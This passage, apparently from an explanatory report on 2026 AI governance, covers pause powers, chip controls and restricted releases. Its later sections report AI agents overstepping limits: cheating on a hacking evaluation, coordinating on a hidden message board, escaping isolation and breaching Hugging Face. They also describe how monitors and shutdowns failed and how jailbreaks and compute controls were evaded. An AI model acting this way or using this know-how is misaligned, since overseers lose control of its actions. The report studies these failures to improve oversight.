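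The rule gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, because a developer that predicts too much has to pay for unneeded safeguards and one that predicts too little may lose weeks of training. The board can also act on a surprise before the model crosses any danger threshold, which is valuable because a surprise suggests that the developer does not understand what it is building.

The invented Larkfield example shows how this would differ from the company's own rule. Suppose Larkfield had forecast that the model would succeed in 5% to 15% of the simulated break-ins on day 30. The model succeeded in four out of ten, well above that range, so Larkfield would have had to revise its forecasts and the board could have stopped the run. However, a model with a true success rate of 15% would do at least that well about one time in twenty. A board that watched dozens of tests at every checkpoint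 would regularly see false alarms, so it would need to repeat a surprising test before forcing a pause.

If Larkfield had forecast 40% and installed suitable safeguards, the same result would not have caused a pause. Developers might therefore ask for very wide ranges, and *Certified Safe* accepts that wide ranges may be reasonable for unusual models. But if a regulator allowed them too often, it could enforce little.

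Restarting a paused run could be difficult. *Certified Safe* suggests that the board could regain confidence if the revised forecasts proved correct, but a paused run produces no new checkpoints to test them against. The board would have to rely on other evidence or resume the run in short, closely watched stages.

No US agency has this power, and *Certified Safe* warns that developers could get around it by understating their planned computing, faking test results, using a model secretly inside the company, or releasing a different model from the one they submitted. Its remedies include inspections, repeat tests by the agency and protection for whistleblowers. The agency could also do harm even if developers complied. Slow approvals would favour large companies that could afford to wait, and the agency would hold the technical secrets of every leading developer, making it an attractive target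 for spies.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

A regulator might also stop a run through the company that owns the machines. SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters, defined partly by a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that theoretical speed would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% of that speed.

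The bill would have required an operator to record the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. An analysis by the California State Assembly compared these checks to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. The operator would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models. It could then have stopped some copies of open-weight models that their original developers could not switch off, as long as the copies ran on rented machines. But the bill did not specify when an operator had to shut machines down.

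*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. One of its authors worked for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. Under the scheme, cloud companies would refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers, log who used what, and report suspicious requests to a regulator. During a pause, they would refuse everyone who lacked approval.

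Only parts of this existed by mid-2026. Cloud companies already knew who paid their bills and could suspend customers under their contracts. The US Commerce Department had proposed requiring these companies to verify foreign customers, mainly because of cyberattacks. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that governments can enforce such checks, as they do in banking. TD Bank received a $1.3 billion penalty in 2024 for failures in its controls, though its case also shows that a large company can neglect such checks for years.

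A customer could evade the checks by splitting a run among several accounts, or by renting machines in a country without such rules. A developer that owned its data centres would have no cloud company to cut it off, so the law would need to cover those sites separately. The cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold stakes in frontier developers and sell AI services themselves, so a broad power to cut off suspicious customers could help them against rivals. A customer may also train one model and serve another on the same cluster, so a hasty shutdown could interrupt a hospital's software along with the training run.

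### Limits built into chips

Hardware controls would work even in a data centre whose owner refused to cooperate. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe several, and the readiness estimates below are theirs, from 2025.

| Control | How it would work | Readiness | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows down after a set number of operations unless an authority renews its licence | Within a year, through updates to the chips' built-in software | Forged licences or altered software |
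| Limits on connections | Chips can exchange data quickly only within a small group | Under a year for early versions | Training spread over many groups or sites |
| Sealed operation counter | A tamper-resistant processor adds up the operations behind a model and halts the run at a limit | Several years of research | One large run divided into smaller ones |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt the weights, so that the model runs only on approved hardware | One to five years | Misuse by the developer itself inside the approved environment |

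None of these controls was in general use for pausing AI training. The closest commercial precedent that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite is Intel On Demand, which activates features on processors after their sale. It shows that a manufacturer can control a chip remotely, but a developer trying to escape a pause would have a strong reason to resist such a mechanism, unlike Intel's customers, who want the features.

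Offline licensing is the most practical of the four in the near term, but how quickly it can stop a run depends on how much computing each licence allows. If a licence lets a chip work at full speed for a week, a refusal to renew it may take up to a week to stop the run. Hourly licences would stop it faster, but a fault at the licensing office could then switch off thousands of chips within hours. A simple counter also doesn't distinguish training from inference, so an expired licence would stop a company's service to customers as well as its research.

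The limits on connections may already be losing their value. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2025 that they could train a model across separate groups of chips and get similar results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between the groups. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that such limits make sense only when combined with controls on total computing power.

Another weakness of every control that counts operations is that the count is only a rough guide to danger. If a better training method halves the computing needed, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^25 and fall below the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to lower the limits as methods improve. Lower limits would gradually bring in smaller companies and university laboratories, making the system harder to run and more likely to cause resentment.

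The power to renew licences could also be abused. A government that controlled it could disable a rival country's chips during a trade dispute, and a thief who stole the signing keys could issue licences to anyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest publishing the hardware designs so that all sides can check them. For model locking, they mention requiring several parties to approve a release. A similar rule for licences would make abuse harder, but it could also let one party keep everyone's chips switched off.

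### Tracing chips and inspecting data centres

Licences and counters only work on chips that have them, so a global pause would also depend on finding hidden clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that manufacturers give each powerful chip a unique identifier and report it to an international registry. Owners would tell the registry whenever they sold or moved a chip. Customs officers could seize unregistered chips, and auditors could check the registry against the machines in data centres.

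Export controls were the main part of this system already in force. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the Netherlands limited exports of the machines that make them. Such controls can slow a country's progress, but they cannot pause a training run using chips already in the country. They also do not bind developers in the exporting country, and most of the leading American companies train their models in the United States. A chip registry would be harder to maintain than one for nuclear material, because factories make millions of these chips a year and they have many ordinary uses. Smugglers could move chips through shell companies, and chips sold before the registry opened would be missing from it unless their owners reported them.

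The proposed inspections borrow from nuclear and chemical arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits declared sites, installs cameras and takes samples that can reveal undeclared work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, one country can request a surprise inspection of another. Data centre inspectors would examine usage logs, cabling and sealed equipment, and might use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared sites.

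These precedents also show that a powerful or determined government can refuse. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear treaty and went on to build weapons. Countries would have further reasons to refuse AI inspections, since a foreign inspector in a data centre might learn commercial or military secrets. As of mid-2026, no treaty gave anyone the right to carry out such inspections.

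Some pauses would be much easier to verify than others. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was idle by checking its electricity use. But if a pause stopped training and let companies keep serving customers, the machines would stay busy, and inspectors would need trustworthy records of what every large group of chips was doing.

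## 2026: models withheld, limited to chosen users or withdrawn

Chip licences and data centre inspections were still proposals in 2026, so that year's restrictions on access relied on simpler methods. Developers voluntarily limited access to several models. The US government forced a withdrawal in June through export regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad.

### April: Mythos Preview

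On 7 April, Anthropic gave only selected technology and cybersecurity companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to a program's makers) in critical infrastructure.

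Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and wanted it to give defenders a head start in repairing their software. Eleven outside partners joined at launch, including AWS, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeedAI. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

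Anthropic based the decision on its own tests and published the results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, and objected that Anthropic was promoting safety worries while withholding the model from all but a few. The suspicion is reasonable, since a warning about a model's power also advertises the model. But Anthropic's claims were easier to check than most such warnings, because Microsoft or Google could verify whether a flaw reported in its own software was real.

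The restriction had no fixed end date. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a more capable successor, both using the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. To make the general release possible, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams in the preceding month and doubled the number of people working on safeguards.

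The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a disguised attack would have to look very innocent to get through. As a result, some ordinary users complained that the model refused legitimate work.

### June: the government orders Fable 5 withdrawn

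At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for all customers.

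The department gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic learned that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

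The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his own bureau had analysed the model, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reported. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards used before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the concern that led to the withdrawal, at least by the end of June.

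Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Amazon resells Claude and develops its own models, so any warning from it deserved both attention and an independent check.

The suspension of Fable 5 ended after 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government that it would look for security risks and deal with them, work with officials on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed these promises in a letter of 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5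 on 26 June, after the government approved them.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane pointed out. In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House of Representatives had already asked what standard the department applied, whether other models had the same ability, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. These are roughly the questions a fair procedure would have settled before the order was issued.

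Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, because Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

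### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases in the letter. One is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. The other is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

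The regulation fits the order poorly, because the department restricted people from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use it had in mind. A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not be exporting anything when somebody uses its model. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user only sends prompts and gets answers, and never sees the model's weights or code. Customers use cloud computing services in much the same way, and the department has treated those services as outside these rules.

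Users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The department could argue that this makes a chat with Fable 5 a controlled release, but *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that unconvincing. The rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The paper argues that the possibility of distillation should likewise not make a chat a controlled release.

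Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order may not be impartial. The lawsuit left the order's legality unresolved. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit other models.

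Those tools fit poorly with the president's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product in one evening may not regard a government request as voluntary. According to Spencer Fane, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after such a request.

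### What Fable 5 customers received

Anthropic told customers on 12 June that it was disabling both models because of the order and that its other models would keep working, and it apologised for the disruption. It also asked AWS to cut off access in every region. AWS passed this on to its customers and said they could keep using other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) includes a copy of the notice that lists the withdrawal as a minor outage in Northern Virginia, although it applied worldwide.

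Neither company's notice described an automatic replacement, so customers apparently had to switch to another model themselves. Since 1 July, after the suspension, Opus 4.8 has handled any request to Fable 5 that a classifier blocks, and the user gets a notification. Customers who bought Fable 5 through cloud companies waited longer for its return because Anthropic restored its own services first.

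The evidence on compensation is incomplete. Anthropic mentioned no refunds in its statements of 12 and 30 June. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based on what users said, described emails offering a partial refund to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June. Some American users said they had received nothing. Users in the European Union did better because EU law lets consumers cancel many digital purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

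Subscribers also lost part of an introductory offer that would have let them use Fable 5 until 23 June. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in paid plans for only one more week, up to half of each user's weekly limit. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* complained about this. Anthropic then extended the offer to 12 July, as Android Authority (2026) reported, and later to 19 July, which gave subscribers about 22 days in total instead of the original 14. Some also got free credits in July, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* presents these as help with the move to pay-as-you-go pricing.

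The public record doesn't show whether business customers received anything. Anthropic probably owed most of them nothing under its standard terms. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), but it sued the government rather than Anthropic.

### August to October: Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

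On 7 August, OpenAI announced that after internal evaluations it "cannot rule out" that Astra, its unreleased next model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own framework then required stronger safeguards, so the company slowed Astra's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release.

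OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra by about four weeks. On 3 September, it began giving the model to selected organisations, and it planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and OpenAI announced plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had likewise sold Fable 5 to the public while restricting its most dangerous abilities.

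On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Restricting access to trustworthy users would not fix this problem. OpenAI's main entry in a comparison of leading models that Anthropic published by mid-November was still GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the newer model was not yet on sale.

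Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, Business Today reported. A developer may limit a launch because it considers the model dangerous, but also because it is short of chips or wants to find faults before a wider release. A staged release therefore counts as a safety measure only if the developer names the danger and explains what must change before others get access.

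### How trusted access works

A trusted-access programme gives approved users a more capable model, or the same model with looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's version, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI sorts users into tiers by how much it trusts them, what they need the model for and how many people their work protects. The lowest tier is for people who want to secure their own code, and the highest is for organisations that can protect others at scale.

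Requirements become stricter as the tools become more powerful. Users may have to prove their identity, sign legal declarations about how they will use the model, meet basic security standards, report abuse and accept monitoring. OpenAI also compares activity with intelligence about known attackers, partly to find stolen accounts, because a thief would get the looser safeguards given to approved users. Company C feared this in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario.

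If a software tester asks for help finding weaknesses in a hospital's booking system, Fable 5's classifiers are set to block the request. The tester may well be defending the hospital, but an attacker could ask for the same thing. With approved access to Mythos, the tester can use the same underlying model for the job. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the November versions of Mythos and Fable scored 75.3% and 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, so Fable's stricter safeguards made little difference to that kind of work.

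Access to Mythos changed several times in 2026. The September entry in this table comes from a third-party guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

| Date | Version | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations, by invitation |
| June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over fifteen countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of Glasswing partners |
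| 12 June | Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some US organisations, with government approval |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Approved US organisations only |
| By 17 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations, which could apply as cyberdefenders or life scientists |

Monitoring deters some of the intended users of these programmes. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days, but a security company may not want another firm to hold a list of its clients' unrepaired flaws. Anthropic has developed a system that runs the monitoring on data the customer stores. Until that system is ready, some approved customers who were already exempt from data storage can keep their exemption, so Anthropic has less information to investigate with if one of those accounts is misused.

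OpenAI's plan lets the company penalise users gradually, by blocking more requests, reducing a user's quota, demanding a new identity check, moving the user to a lower tier or ending access altogether. Automated checks will sometimes mistake a researcher studying an attack for someone carrying one out, and losing access halfway through a repair could leave a system exposed. The plan does not describe a way to appeal, but a programme that can remove people within minutes needs staff who can restore their access almost as fast.

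### How much time staged access gives defenders

Project Glasswing is based on the idea that defenders can repair software before attackers get a comparable model. If Mythos Preview had found 3,000 flaws and programmers could repair 100 a week, the repairs would take 30 weeks, but Fable 5 launched only nine weeks after Mythos Preview. Staged access therefore helps most when the developer also pays for repairs. Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million in credits for using the model.

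The head start can also disappear quickly. Judging by Anthropic's own tests, its more widely available Opus 5.5 would, without its safeguards, have been better at hacking than the restricted Mythos 5.1. It scored 67.6% on simulated cyberattacks, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Both models were current in September, so by then the classifiers on Opus 5.5 were providing much of the protection that restricted access had provided in April.

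OpenAI argued in April that restricting such models to a very small number of approved partners "misses the central challenge". It said that attackers were already using ordinary models and that other developers would soon catch up. It wanted to reach small hospitals, schools and water companies through the security firms that already served them. Five months later, it reserved Astra's full cyber functions for a small group. The two positions are compatible because Astra was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models. Still, the company had found that starting with a small group was sometimes right.

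The complaint that staged access favours incumbents is strongest for the first months of Glasswing. The partners included several of the world's largest technology companies, and small firms could not apply. Anthropic gave the partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, but it was also Anthropic's best model for programming in general, so staff who learned to use it early would have an advantage over competitors' staff in other work. There is a practical case for starting with Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, since a repair to widely used software protects millions of people, but it does not justify keeping access limited to such organisations.

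Anthropic has since reduced this advantage. Security teams can now apply for access, and the price has fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens. A small company with few references may still find it harder than a bank to pass the vetting.

Most of these cases involved little outside review. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers try to break its safeguards, but it decided for itself who could use Mythos. Government control is not necessarily better. In June, the Commerce Department imposed it without published criteria or an appeal, and stopped defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. An outside reviewer could also check whom a developer turns away, since a company has a commercial reason to favour its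 partners and refuse its rivals.

The few months' notice that staged access gives is also much less useful against a model that could help design a pathogen than against one that could help attack software. A software company can send its users a repair within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer. Anthropic's separate programme for life scientists mainly lets legitimate researchers continue work that the safeguards would otherwise block.

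Restricting customers' access to a model does not necessarily restrict the developer's own use either. The June order was unusual because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but American staff could lawfully keep using both models. OpenAI went further in August when it stopped some internal uses of Astra. The need for such limits was clear by then, because Anthropic had reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during its own evaluations.

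## July to October 2026: OpenAI stops and restarts training

OpenAI disclosed six stops between July and October 2026, including its August limits on Astra. The stops ranged from ending employees' use of a single model to halting most work on the company's best models, and several overlapped.

| Dates in 2026 | What stopped | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Employees' use of one model built for long tasks | OpenAI added safeguards and restored access |
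| From about 20 July | Frontier-model inference in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet | OpenAI cleared workloads one at a time |
| From 7 August | Internal Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Each workload could resume once it met the rules |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | OpenAI hardened its research environments and widened its monitoring |
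| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | OpenAI first ran smaller training jobs and evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | OpenAI repaired the faults and had AI agents attack its defences |

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its own staff's use of a long-running model after the model misbehaved, and had restored access with new safeguards. The same day, its security staff were discovering a much more serious problem. Fortune later called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns, which is true only if the earlier pause in internal deployment doesn't count as a pause in development.

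### Missed chances to stop the Hugging Face breach

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

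The trouble had begun in May. OpenAI had given agents in many of the training environments no internet access and no way to communicate with each other, but some agents started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both late that month.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

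The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI found signs of a serious compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

The interruption from 5 to 7 July was in effect a short pause with an inadequate test for restarting. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders handling the incident either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although responders had seen it eight days before. As a result, nobody had to show that the agents would behave differently once the service was back. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

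Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation runs until an alert on 19 July. It linked the runs to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced the link the next day. It also quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its frontier RL runs.

An investigation by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Stopping even a hundred agents would have left many others able to continue from the shared notes.

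OpenAI also found a cause of the breach that better isolation alone would not remove. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during an RL run that helped produce the research model, and the training had reinforced them. If a model is learning to cheat through RL, its developer has a reason to stop the RL as well as the evaluation in which the cheating caused harm.

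### What stopped in July and August

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters, but only for runs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Reinforcement learning depends on inference, so the pause would also have stopped any reinforcement learning runs of that kind. Customers kept their service because the breach had not affected OpenAI's products.

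OpenAI then limited work on Astra on 7 August, although that model was not involved in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal work now had to meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. Astra work that already met these controls could continue.

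OpenAI's framework required a full halt for a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI wrote stricter rules and stopped only the work that didn't meet them. That is defensible if the rules were good enough, since pausing work that already met them would have achieved nothing. However, OpenAI itself decided whether the rules were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time.

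On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, but gave no start or end date. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold while smaller training jobs and evaluations tested the safeguards and the models' behaviour. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, that hold ended on 28 August.

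Restarting on a small scale is sensible because it gives a developer a chance to find faults before thousands of agents can exploit them, but it can miss faults that appear only at scale. A single agent has little use for a message board, for example, and the agents behind the breach worked together to do what few could have done alone.

### From a detector to a stopped run

By August, OpenAI had also changed how it decided when to interrupt a run. Its earlier monitoring focused on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL, which it had considered the riskiest work, and did not cover some other work with tools. The breach happened during an evaluation in which OpenAI was not using the guardrails from its products. OpenAI's technical report concludes that those guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

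The new system covers all RL and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools, including everyday use by employees.

In the first layer, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They need the whole sequence because a single step, such as opening a settings file, can be harmless in one task and part of an intrusion in another.

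If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that the alarm is false. It allows 30 minutes for raising the alert and 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm.

Under these limits, staff could take up to an hour to order a stop. Suppose the system flags a concern at 2:00 a.m. and pages the staff at 2:30. They investigate, remain unsure and order a stop at 3:00. OpenAI's Control Room may need another 35 seconds to cut off the model's output. In that hour, an agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions, and 700 such agents could take 252,000.

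Even an hour is not a firm maximum, because it is counted from when the monitors flag a concern, and the first 30 minutes are only a target. During the July breach, one agent gave another six minutes to carry out an unauthorised step. People cannot supervise at that pace, so the most dangerous actions need to trigger an automatic stop, after which staff decide whether the run may continue.

The best part of the rule is that staff who are unsure should stop the run, and the person who wants to continue has to settle the doubt. But the rule relies on a strict reading of "false positive", because knowing the source of an alarm does not make it false. On 27 June, responders knew which evaluation had caused the alarm, and the run continued anyway.

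### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses 20% of the computing power of the inference being monitored, rather than of training as a whole. If an RL run used 1,000 chips to generate the model's attempts and 500 to adjust its weights, monitoring the attempts would take about 200 more, which is 13% of the original 1,500. Pretraining generates no attempts, so it would need no extra chips. OpenAI notes that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

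This is a large recurring cost, but a serious incident is also expensive. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time, delayed research and the damage to Hugging Face.

A developer under commercial pressure could save money by monitoring only a sample of its runs. Sampling would work reasonably well for measuring how often a model misbehaves, but poorly for stopping a particular escape, because monitoring one run in ten would miss most single incidents. Letting the team that pays for a run decide how closely to monitor it would also be risky.

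### Bringing back one workload at a time

After the July halt, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way of running code. It then checked whether each workload, such as an evaluation or training experiment, could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others first needed changes, including stronger isolation for model-written code and network barriers that would hold even if one component failed. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges in its systems.

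A restart of this kind has no single end date. If a developer has 300 workloads and can clear ten each working day, the first resume immediately and the last resume about six weeks later. When OpenAI announced its two-week RL pause on 18 August, a significant number of Astra and other hacking-related workloads were still on hold, so two OpenAI researchers could honestly have given different answers about whether the pause was over.

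OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. This order made sense because the company needed that work to find out whether the rest could restart. Moving product teams first would have expanded the use of its models before OpenAI learned how they behaved under the new controls.

Workloads meant to improve safety can still be dangerous, however. The breach came from a safety test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Such tests may deserve to run first, but they also need the strongest isolation. OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to Astra and to all hacking-related work, which seems right, although this also slowed some of the research OpenAI most needed.

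Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. People cannot inspect hundreds of changing workloads by hand as fast as agents work. But a developer that relies on models to clear workloads for a restart must first establish that those models are trustworthy.

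### 20 September: the alarm worked, the shutdown failed

A real incident tested the new system within weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the model found a configuration error that gave it limited internet access and used it to question a public chatbot, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

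The harm appears to have been slight, but the circumstances were worrying. The model was doing ordinary research and got around its isolation when the permitted tool failed, whereas the agents in July had been working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported.

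| Step | Slowest case under the August rule | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern | Within 15 minutes |
| A person responds | Staff start to investigate at once | About 3 minutes later |
| The run stops | 30 minutes after the alert | About two and a half hours after a person responded |

Detection was faster than the rule required, but the stop came about two hours after the rule's deadline. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, having the automatic shutdown was worse than not having one that day, because it gave staff a reason not to act. An alert should therefore stay open until the system confirms that the model has stopped producing output, and go to a second person if that confirmation does not arrive within a minute or two.

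OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. Work could resume only after the company had validated its repairs and completed more simulated attacks. OpenAI later described restarting RL training and internal inference but did not mention pretraining, which suggests that pretraining may never have stopped.

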